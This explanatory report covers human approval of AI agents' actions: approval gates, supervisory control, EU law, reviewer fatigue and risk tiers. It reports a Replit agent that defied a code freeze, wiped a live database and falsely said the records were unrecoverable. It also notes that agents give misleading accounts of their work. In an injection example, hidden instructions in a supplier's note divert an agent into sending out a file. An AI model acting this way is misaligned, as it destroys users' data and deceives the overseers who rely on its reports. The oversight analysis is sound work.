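# Human approval of AI agents' actions in finance, war and industry, and how far it can scale

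## What it means to approve an agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with tools, software or machines. Most current agents run on a large language model, as chatbots do. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, whereas an agent's output goes to other software that executes it, for example by deleting a file, transferring money or moving a robot arm. The model then receives the result and chooses the next step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that agents may, among other things, silently edit or delete files, leak sensitive information, make unauthorised payments or publish private data.

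An action is one step with an effect outside the model, such as a command, a payment, an order, a message or a machine movement. Per-action approval is the rule that no action takes effect until a person, the reviewer, has approved that particular action. An approval gate enforces this rule by holding each proposed action until the reviewer approves or rejects it, or the request expires.

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, was working on a project for SaaStr, a community for software founders. The user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent ran a database command that wiped live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely reported that no one could restore them. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on controlling agents, notes among other gaps that the freeze consisted of words the model could ignore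 and that no human saw the exact change before it ran. Unlike an instruction in a prompt, a gate is code outside the model, and the command does not run until that code releases it.

### One approval, from proposal to log

In an example from the lecture, an agent that helps run a university course has to open a make-up quiz for one student. At first it only writes a proposal. The proposal names the operation, the course, the quiz and the student, and gives the opening and closing times, 17:40 and 18:30 on a particular day. It contains a digital fingerprint of the questions, a short code that software computes from the text and that changes if the text does. It also states two conditions that must hold when the action runs: the student has not yet attempted the quiz, and nobody has published it.

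The system then holds the proposal. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for business software in which the system saves a snapshot of the complete call (the tool, its parameters, the records they refer to and a risk assessment), sends a request to whoever has authority over that tool, and suspends that task. The agent can work on other tasks while it waits.

To judge an agent's action, the reviewer needs a request that shows the target, its current state, the exact change and the reason. If an agent asks to open a quiz, for example, the target might be one quiz for one student, the current state "unpublished, no attempts", and the change that this student can open it for fifty minutes. The reason might be that she was ill on the day of the test. If any of these is missing, the reviewer has to guess. A reviewer who sees the change but not the current state cannot tell, for instance,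 whether the agent will create a file or overwrite one.

The reviewer approves or rejects the action. Some systems, including the LangChain programming toolkit, also let the reviewer edit the action's parameters before approving it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A rejection can go back to the agent with the reviewer's reason. The reviewer may also do nothing, so the designer has to decide in advance what silence means. According to the lecture, an operator's absence must never count as permission. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare gives sample code for expense claims in its developer documentation, *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, in which a claim can wait up to seven days. The samples include a reminder after four hours and a referral to a manager after twenty-four, and a claim that runs out of time stops with an error.

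After approval, the gate checks the situation again before the action runs, because minutes or days may have passed since the reviewer looked. It checks that the questions are the same, that the student is still the only recipient, and that there have been no attempts so far. If anything has changed, the gate stops the action and the agent prepares a new proposal. Otherwise the action runs, and the system logs who approved what, when, and what then happened. The record of what happened should come from the course system itself, because the agent's own report is not evidence and can be wrong, as the Replit agent's report about the lost data was.

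### Why the approval must cover the exact effect

A reviewer who says yes to "May I fix the grades and notify everyone?" approves a goal, and the agent decides afterwards which students' grades to change, what scores to enter and whom to notify. Asking this way is quicker, but it gives the agent much wider authority than the question suggests.

The technical remedy is to bind the approval to the proposal. The gate computes a fingerprint of the entire proposal and stores it with the approval, along with the reviewer's identity, an expiry time (fifteen minutes in the lecture's version) and a single-use number that stops the agent from running the same approved payment twice. When the agent tries to act, the gate computes the fingerprint again. If the agent is about to publish grades for 120 students and one score has changed since the approval, the fingerprints don't match and the approval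 is void.

This controls what the software releases, but not what the reviewer reads before approving it. If the agent writes the summary on the reviewer's screen, the reviewer is approving the agent's description of the action, which may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) therefore pairs "effect binding" with "trusted rendering" in its subtitle, meaning that software the agent cannot influence should produce the display from the same data that the gate will enforce. The display has to match that data but present it in a form the reviewer can understand, because a person can't use a fingerprint, however exact, to judge whether the quiz questions are good.

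Even an accurate approval request may not show enough to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note divert the agent partway through. The agent then asks permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request describes the action accurately, but the action is forbidden because of the steps that came before it.

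### What counts as one action

Suppose someone tells an agent to book a trip to a conference. Counted as a task, that is one action, and a reviewer could approve it before the agent had looked up any prices. Counted as commitments to other people, it is perhaps twelve: two flights, a seat, a hotel, two train tickets, insurance and the conference fee, plus messages to the hotel, the organisers, a colleague and the employer's travel office. An agent that works through a web browser, as a person would, makes several hundred clicks to book the same trip.

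All of these counts are correct, but each gives "a human approves every action" a different meaning. With one request, the reviewer sees no prices or dates. With twelve, she sees each step that costs money or reaches another person. With several hundred, nearly every request concerns a date menu or a cookie notice, and the request to approve the payment looks like all the others. This is likely to cause approval fatigue, in which a reviewer checks requests less carefully as she answers many of them, most of them harmless.

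Agent products differ in which actions they require users to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares 15 agent systems, most of which require approval for individual commands or calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires it for each shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system), and ChatGPT Actions requires it for each call to an outside service. OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot instead let operations proceed inside a sandbox, a sealed-off workspace, and interrupt the user only when an operation would cross its boundary. Several systems let users write rules about what to allow, block or ask about.

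The single command is a natural unit of approval for software, because agents act by issuing commands, but it is a poor guide to consequences. The command that emptied the SaaStr database was three words long, and a reviewer who saw only those words would have needed to know what they would do to live data. One harmless-looking script may contain a thousand operations, while fifty separate commands may only read files. Customers can therefore tell little from a vendor's promise of approval for every action unless the vendor also defines what counts as one action.

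### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually sort systems by the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person decides. If an agent pays suppliers, for example, each payment waits for the treasurer. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The payments go out while the treasurer watches a screen with a stop button. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in time. The payments settle at once, and the treasurer reads the list the next morning. Per-action approval is the strict form of having a human in the loop.

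The three phrases are familiar from the debate about weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, used them to classify robotic weapons by whether a human must command an attack, can override one, or has no part in it. The report also showed how limited the power to override can be, quoting the military writer Peter Singer on an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds and gives its operator about half a second to use a veto. For this reason Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but supervised too little to matter. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive used different terms. The directive's term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons that a human supervises as well as those that nobody does.

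The loop itself is older and was originally a control loop, in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, an actuator makes a correction, and the sensor measures again. Engineers in the 1940s found that they could treat a gunner or a pilot as the controller and describe the person with the same sort of equations as the machinery. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, credits Tustin in Britain in 1944 and James, Nichols and Phillips in the United States in 1947 with the first published models of this kind, for tanks and aircraft. Later work applied the approach to ships, cars and chemical plants.

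Machine learning added another meaning, in which people label data or correct a model's output to improve the model. Mitchell and colleagues argue that all these meanings now apply to the user of an AI agent. The user has a duty to prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and to authorise consequential actions, as in weapons policy, and their responses can be used as training data, as in machine learning. Someone who clicks "approve" on a coding agent's command may be doing all three, probably without having been told that their response could be used for training.

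Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the loop metaphor is no longer useful. They distinguish a control loop, where the person's decision changes what the machine does, from an information loop, where the person is only told about it, as when a colleague promises to "keep you in the loop". They object that the phrase "in the loop" lets a vendor claim the first while supplying the second. They add that most deployed decision systems have no loop at all, since nothing returns to its starting point. This second objection fits an AI agent less well than a program that scores loan applications, because an agent observes the results of its actions and acts again, and an approval gate sits between its choice and the effect. The first objection applies fully, because a reviewer who cannot tell what a request will do has the formal power to stop it but no basis for deciding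 whether to.

### Supervisory control, the older alternative

Engineers had reasons to avoid commanding machines one movement at a time long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled vehicles and arms for underwater work, where murky water limits the operator's view and the manipulator is slow and clumsy. One remedy was supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and limits, a computer at the site carries out the work for short periods using its own sensors, and the person watches and steps in when necessary. For example, an operator could record once how to take a nut off a bolt, then run the whole sequence with a single button.

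Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared supervising a machine to managing a human subordinate. He described the end point of this development as one person supervising several machines at once. His framework has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. The supervisor puts most of their effort into giving instructions beforehand and making corrections afterwards, and no stage requires them to approve each movement.

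The 1978 report also introduced a much-cited scale of ten levels of automation. At the bottom the person does everything, and at the top the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. The middle of the scale matters most for approval gates. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At level seven it acts first and reports afterwards. In aviation, an arrangement like level five is called "management by consent", a phrase Wilson and colleagues find in a 1991 work by Billings. It obliges pilots to stay at least partly aware of what the aircraft is doing.

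A single scale, though, doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different degree. At a typical approval gate, the agent has done the first three, and a person reviews the chosen action before it is carried out. The reviewer therefore makes the final decision, but someone or something else has collected the facts behind it.

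Whether supervisory control suits AI agents is an open question, because Sheridan's machines followed instructions that people had written, while an agent works out its own method. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects for about forty minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised the work. The study expanded Sheridan's five stages to seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets, in which developers turn repeated guidance into reusable instructions. The developers spread their supervision over the whole task, and the list has no separate stage for permitting single commands. Nineteen volunteers can't represent the whole profession, and mistakes are easier to fix in programming than in most work, since developers can usually undo a bad change.

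There are four views on how much of this work should be done through approval. The first is that a person should decide on every action. The second is that agents should consult people only about plans and high-risk actions. The third is that automated checks should handle single actions while people monitor, and the fourth is that agents should be limited to what people can supervise. People who hold these views disagree about whether reviewers have the time, whether they catch harmful actions, and whether they can judge one step of a long plan.

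## The case for a human decision on every action

People who want a human decision on every action can put their case as an argument with four premises:

1. Agents fail in ways that testing does not foresee.
2. Some effects of an agent's actions are irreversible.
3. The only protection against an irreversible effect is to stop the action beforehand.
4. Only a person can answer for a decision.

Together, these arguments imply that an agent should wait for a person's approval before doing something irreversible. The action should wait because failures can be unforeseen and the effects can't be undone. A person, rather than another program, should approve it because, on this view, only a person can answer for the decision.

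### Who holds these premises

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are hard to test. Developers build them to work in many settings without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail. Testing behaviour over many steps also costs far more than testing single answers, and they think most organisations that use agents can't afford to do it reliably. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Mike Kazmier, head of AI at Banyan Software, which buys and runs software companies, compared agents to highly intelligent five-year-olds, who do amazing things but now and then run in front of a car.

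Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them, and proposed to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Some months later Anthropic tried again with better models and oversight tools, including a second agent as chief executive, and the business in Anthropic's own offices did much better. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The trial is a good example of an agent that did well in one office and badly in another, but it doesn't show how often agents fail today, because the sums were small and the models are no longer the newest.

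Mitchell and colleagues describe the consequences of agents' mistakes as "costly or irreversible", but some costly mistakes can be reversed. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, nobody can undo the disclosure. A deleted database may only be costly if someone can restore the records, as was possible at SaaStr. Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends partly on the organisation's preparation, such as keeping backups that the agent cannot reach.

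The claim that only prevention helps is nearly true by definition, since protection against an irreversible effect has to work before the effect occurs. Mitchell and colleagues defend a looser version, arguing that people cannot reliably catch errors from outputs alone, so someone must assess the agent's actions as they happen. But a program can also stop an action in time without a reviewer, and so can a permission setting that blocks the agent from opening the confidential file. The case for a human reviewer therefore rests mostly on the last premise, about responsibility.

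Some of the plainest statements of that premise come from business. Kazmier told TechTarget that at Banyan "the person is still responsible for the output" of the AI. Dan Leiva, founder of the advisory firm CXAmplify, said that companies must name a human who is responsible for a decision, and that in some regulatory, ethical or legal matters a human must make the final decision. A familiar reason for this view is that a program cannot lose its licence, pay damages or go to prison.

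There is a further reason to have a named person approve an agent's actions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which one company makes the model, another builds the agent and a third puts it to work, and none has all the information about what the agent will do. After an accident, each can blame the others. An approval records that one identifiable person decided on this action at this time.

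### From grave actions to every action

So far the argument covers only irreversible actions. It extends to every action only if nobody can reliably pick out the irreversible ones in advance.

There is a decent case for having a person approve every action, since it avoids having to sort the serious actions from the rest. If nobody can list all the ways an agent may fail, no list of the actions that need approval can be complete. Such actions can look ordinary, as the command that emptied the SaaStr database was three words long and the file in the invoice example was called report.csv. A rule that sends only serious actions to a person depends on someone, or some program, recognising them, and that may go wrong with exactly the kind of action that testing missed.

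Few people who accept the four premises conclude that a human must decide on every action. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the technology services company Cognizant, comes closest. He told TechTarget that people must sign off on any transaction that the company's agents initiate, for reasons such as legal review, regulation or ethics, and that Cognizant builds this requirement into the agents. But an agent may take many steps, such as commands or clicks, to prepare a single transaction. Hodjat also does not see the rule as permanent. "As we trust the system more, we want to delegate more," he said, and Cognizant has begun to let agents act alone and refer unusual cases to a person.

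That plan fits badly with the premise that testing does not reveal every failure, because a year of correct transactions is itself a kind of test. Anyone who relaxes approval as trust grows is accepting a track record as some evidence that an agent is reliable. That seems reasonable, but it departs from the strict position.

Leiva wants a human decision only for some classes of work. An agent would decide routine matters alone, such as how to route a parcel; a person would review exceptions, such as an odd return; and a person would make the final decision where law or ethics requires it. Mitchell and colleagues strongly defend human oversight, but they also do not call for approval of every action. They recommend an explicit check before an agent takes a consequential path, and limits on what it may do without permission, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need human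 judgement. For related actions, they suggest that the agent finish a unit of work and show all the changes at once.

### What EU law requires

European discussions of human oversight usually focus on Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and Article 22 of its data protection law. Neither article requires the person accountable for a decision to approve it beforehand. If accountability depended on prior approval, laws on automated decisions would probably include that rule.

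Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must also supply it in a form that enables the people in charge of oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

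- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

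A person on the loop could do all of this, since she can reverse an output or stop a running system without having approved anything first. Article 14 also requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks", the system's autonomy and the context of use. A provider might conclude that a particular system is dangerous enough to need an approval gate, but the article does not require one for high-risk systems in general.

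The EU's AI Act requires human approval of each action in only one case, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers may lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

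Article 14's provision on automation bias is weaker than it may look, because the provider has to enable people to remain aware of the tendency, but no one has to show that they resist it. Mitchell and colleagues, citing work that includes Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules, note that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require of them.

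Many agents fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that selects students for a university would probably be high-risk, but one that books conference travel probably would not. They also think the Act's approach to oversight generally suits agents poorly, because agents are meant to work largely without people.

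The high-risk duties, including Article 14, do not apply yet. In an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, most high-risk systems already in use by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. For machinery, the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

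The European Union's data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains automated processing as processing without human intervention.

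This covers much less than every action. An agent that pays a company's electricity bill normally makes no decision about an individual. An agent that handles a loan application may take dozens of steps, such as fetching a credit record and filling in forms, and a refusal at the end is the step most likely to count as a decision about the applicant.

Article 22 also has three exceptions. An organisation may leave such a decision to a machine if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So an online lender that meets these terms can let its agent refuse an applicant in seconds, and have an employee look at the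 case only if the applicant asks.

The wording of Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council approved its position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted one, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The 2016 wording stands until the two agree on a text.

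Both laws separate answering for what a system does from deciding on each of its actions. Article 14 puts duties on the companies that supply and use high-risk systems, and Article 22 gives individuals a claim against the organisation that controls their data. This separation is common elsewhere, as when a railway company answers for its signals although nobody approves each change of light. The premise that only a person can answer for a decision may well be true, but it leads to per-action approval only if the person who answers for a decision must also have made it.

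A supporter could reply that corporate responsibility is too diffuse to make anyone careful, and that a reviewer will check more closely if she knows her name will be in the log. That may be true, but checking more closely might not help her. In some well-known accidents, the person who took the blame had little chance of preventing the failure.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish borrowed the term to describe how people who work with automated systems can take the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2016) analysed several high-profile accidents and their media coverage. The people blamed included the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner that crashed in 2009. In the published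 version, Elish (2019) describes how accountability shifted from the automated parts of the system, and the people who controlled it through that automation, to the operators closest to the event, who had "only limited knowledge, capacity, or control".

Law can help put the blame for automation's failures on people, as it does with pilots. In Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), she notes that US aviation rules hold the pilot responsible and that courts have consistently upheld those rules. A modern pilot may have only partial control of the aircraft, yet still takes the blame when something goes wrong. She stresses that this is more than scapegoating, because the system is structured so that it consistently deflects responsibility, whether or not anyone intends it. Press coverage can also deflect responsibility. MIT Technology Review recounts one of her cases, in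 which the media kept alive the belief that a sophisticated autopilot bore no fault, even though research had by then shown how badly people cope when they have to take over at the last minute in an emergency.

An approval gate can put a reviewer in the same position. Suppose a treasurer approves the request to send report.csv in the invoice example because everything she can see looks right. The log then shows her name, the time and the word "approved". Although accurate, that record makes her look like the cause of a leak she had no means of recognising. Requiring a named decision, which seemed to solve the problem of many hands, has moved the blame to the one person in the chain who neither built nor configured anything.

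Current practice leans toward a human decision on every action. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users. Companies and policymakers tell users to audit, review and double-check, but almost no product gives them the means to do it well. Legal compliance may add to the pressure. According to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, how far the person in charge of oversight followed the provider's instructions will matter after an accident. Providers therefore have a reason to write long instructions, whether or not anyone could follow them all day.

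Elish's cases are a weaker objection to per-action approval when the action can wait. Her operators had to understand and act in an emergency that was getting worse, and doing nothing was dangerous. At an approval gate, doing nothing is usually safe, because the action waits. A reviewer who does not understand a request can leave it, ask a question or refuse. She is better placed than someone on the loop with a stop button, who has to notice the problem before it takes effect. Some actions, such as braking a vehicle or shooting down a rocket, cannot wait, and for those the comparison with the pilot holds.

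### When a reviewer can fairly take responsibility

The best reply to Elish is to accept her cases and ask what was missing from them. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an approval if she had enough time and information to judge the request and the authority to refuse it. Several sources support parts of this. Leiva insists on authority, the IAPP article lists "AI literacy, training and authority", and Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Sterz and others, hold that an overseer must want to do the job well, be rewarded for doing it well, and be competent to do it.

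The time a reviewer has for each request depends more on the rest of her work than on the gate, which can hold an action for days. Suppose that checking a supplier payment properly takes four minutes. One person can then check 120 in eight hours without a break, and any payment beyond that takes time from the others. An employer who wants the reviewer to answer for her approvals has to keep the number of requests below that level or hire more reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks, and an end to productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They suggest tracking warning signs, such as a fall in the time spent on each review while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the figures to assess performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to think about their speed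 instead of the request, since being too fast or too slow could count against them.

The approver needs more information than an accurate request provides. The treasurer needed to know what was in report.csv and what the agent had read before it asked, so she needed access to the earlier steps and permission to examine them. This information has to come from somewhere other than the agent's own account. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop helps only if she "can independently see into the loop".

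She also has to understand what she sees, which takes knowledge of both the agent and the work, and a company can lose that knowledge over time. Fern Halper, an industry analyst, told TechTarget about call centres where AI agents take over the work of junior staff and pass the hard cases to people. Because the juniors no longer handle simple cases, they don't learn how to handle complicated ones. Partly for this reason, Mitchell and colleagues want employers to have reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. A company that doesn't do this may meet the information condition today but fail it in five years, even if its software stays the same.

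Even when a job description gives a reviewer authority to stop an action, penalties for using it can undermine that authority. Leiva's test is whether someone can say that a decision looks wrong and stop it without a penalty. Otherwise, "no one's going to push the red button". The penalty can be informal. A reviewer whose refusals hold up a colleague's work, or whose manager asks about each one, will learn to refuse less often. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not benefit from the approval, so a sales manager whose bonus depends on a deal should not approve the discount that an agent proposes.

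Authority over single requests may not be enough either. An essay on AIhub extends Elish's idea to the largely invisible workers who correct the output of AI systems. They have to keep correcting failures they have no authority to fix, while the system gets the credit for being reliable. A reviewer is in a similar position if she can reject the same bad payment forty times but cannot have the agent switched off or repaired. If the forty-first gets through, it is fair to hold her responsible only if someone was obliged to act on her rejections.

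If one of these conditions fails, it seems fair for responsibility to move to whoever caused the failure. That might be the manager who set the quota, the developer whose display hid the file's contents, or the executive who penalized refusals. Along with each decision, the approval log would then need to record its circumstances, such as how many requests the reviewer had that day, how long the request was open and what the screen showed.

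These conditions make per-action approval fairer, but they are hard to meet when people must approve every action. A treasurer can have the time, information and authority to judge ten payments a day, but not several hundred browser clicks, and each trivial request takes time she needs for the serious ones. A strict defender's only consistent answer is to slow the agent down until it proposes no more actions than people can properly judge, but the organisation then gives up much of the speed it bought the agent for.

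## The case for asking only about plans and high-risk actions

Supporters of selective approval accept that agents fail in unforeseen ways and that some failures are permanent. Unlike supporters of the strict view, they treat the reviewer's attention as limited and would reserve it for decisions where it can change the outcome. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", while sending none leaves the agent's autonomy unbounded.

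Risk-tiered approval means asking a person only about actions above a set level of risk and letting the rest proceed. Plan approval means asking a person to approve or reject a proposed series of actions once, before the agent starts. A system can use both, with a person approving the plan and the agent asking again only before the riskiest steps.

### How a tiered rule sorts actions

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three tiers of actions. The agent carries out low-risk, routine actions, such as web searches, without asking, and the system logs them. After a medium-risk action, such as saving a draft email, the system notifies the user and the agent keeps working. The agent must wait for approval before taking a high-risk, irreversible or expensive action.

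Reversibility usually matters most, because a mistake that someone can undo in a minute rarely justifies an interruption. The value at stake limits how much harm a mistake can do. Who is affected also matters, since a user can accept a risk to her own files but not to a stranger's. Unfamiliar tasks call for more caution because an agent's record on familiar ones is weak evidence of how it will perform. An agent has good reason to ask when it is uncertain, but it shouldn't skip approval just because it is confident. The research firm Gartner recommends sending complaints, regulated advice and legal matters to a person however confident the agent appears, in guidance published in Japanese by ITmedia (2026).

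Here is how such a rule might sort six actions:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Value at stake | Who is affected | New or uncertain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read last month's invoices | Nothing to undo | None directly | Nobody | No | Proceeds |
| Save a draft reply to a customer | Yes | None until sent | Nobody yet | Agent unsure of the facts | Proceeds, user notified |
| Pay the usual software bill | Perhaps, by refund | $40 | The company | No | Proceeds, user notified |
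| Pay a regular supplier at a new bank account | Often not | $9,000 | Company and supplier | New account | Waits for approval |
| Delete a customer database | Only from a backup | Possibly the whole business | Customers and staff | Rare action | Waits for two people |
| Restart a safety-critical industrial process | No | Injuries, lost production | Workers and neighbours | Depends on the plant's condition | Waits for the plant operator |

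A rule that checked only the supplier's name would classify the $9,000 payment as routine. The new account makes the payment worth having a person check, because fraudsters often pose as a supplier and send new bank details. The industrial restart example comes from *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), which also lists permanently blocking a bank account among the actions that software should hold for a person's approval.

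Designers can sometimes make an action less risky instead of adding an approval request. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and recycle bins wherever the task allows. An agent that moves files to a recycle bin needs less supervision than one that erases them, although someone still has to control who can empty the bin.

Some systems estimate the risk of each action as it comes up. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* gives the strongest published result for this approach. RTBAS, a research system, reportedly prevented all targeted attacks with a 2% loss of usefulness. That is encouraging about attacks, but it is weaker evidence about an agent's ordinary mistakes.

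### Approving a plan instead of its steps

An agent asked to arrange a conference trip might propose flying out on Tuesday and back on Friday, booking a hotel near the venue for under $200 a night, registering at the member rate, and spending no more than $1,800 in total. Reading this plan, the traveller may notice that the conference ends on Wednesday. If she saw only a request to buy the Friday ticket, with the right name and a fair price, she could easily approve it.

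*Securing Computer-Use Agents* distinguishes plan previews from step confirmations. A plan preview shows the intended work before anything consequential happens, so a person can judge whether the approach makes sense. A step confirmation lets her judge one exact action before it happens, when that action is irreversible, ambiguous or unusual. People may read plans more critically than single permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), though a plan may simply contain more to disagree with.

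Rejecting a plan does not have to end the task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes "co-planning", in which developers do more than approve or reject a plan. They draft it with the agent, refine their prompts and supply partial solutions before the work begins.

Plan approval gives up precision in return. When the traveller approves the plan, nobody knows which flight the agent will choose or what it will cost, so she is authorising a range of actions. The plan protects her only where its limits are clear enough to enforce. Software can stop a booking that would take the total above $1,800, but it cannot easily enforce "a sensible hotel". In the workflow of *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the agent must look for ambiguities before it carries out a plan. If a consequential choice is still open, it must ask the user before doing any work that depends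 on the answer.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful and *H* the loss it would cause. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, and *k* the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. With review, it falls to *p* × (1 − *c*) × *H*, but the organisation also pays *k*. Review therefore pays when

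*p* × *c* × *H* > *k*.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic measured among paid testers. If a review takes 30 seconds and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, each review costs $0.50. When the possible harm is $10,000, the expected benefit is 0.001 × 0.136 × $10,000 = $1.36, so the review is worthwhile. When the possible harm is $1,000, the expected benefit is about $0.14, and the company loses money by asking for approval. A review breaks even when the possible harm is about $3,700.

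These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If one action in 100 is harmful, the break-even point drops to about $370. A more careful review can also be worth more than a quick one when the stakes are high. Suppose four minutes of checking, at a cost of $4, raises the catch rate to 80%. On the $10,000 action, the expected benefit is then $8, for a net gain of $4, compared with $0.86 for the quick look. On a $1,000 action, both reviews lose money, and the careful one loses more.

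Gartner's guidance reserves prior approval for cases where a wrong action would cost more than the delay. That rule omits how likely a mistake is and how likely a reviewer is to catch it. In the example, a $1,000 error costs far more than thirty seconds of waiting, but it doesn't justify the review. The formula is incomplete too, because it omits the cost of wrongly rejecting good actions and requires putting a price on harms such as an injury or a leaked medical record. For those harms, an organisation may reasonably require approval whatever the formula's result.

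### What happens when the reviewer tires

The calculation treats the catch rate as fixed, although it probably falls as requests pile up. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer whose reliability depends on how many requests she has already answered:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

Here *ℓ* is the number of requests so far and *C* is her capacity. She catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity. Each further request lowers the share she catches by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she catches half of the dangerous actions at her fiftieth request and a fifth from her sixty-fifth onward.

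To test the model, Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Many were deliberately ambiguous or disguised. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. Turan then varied the risk score above which an action went to the simulated reviewer, and counted the dangerous actions that either the software allowed or the tired reviewer approved.

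| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

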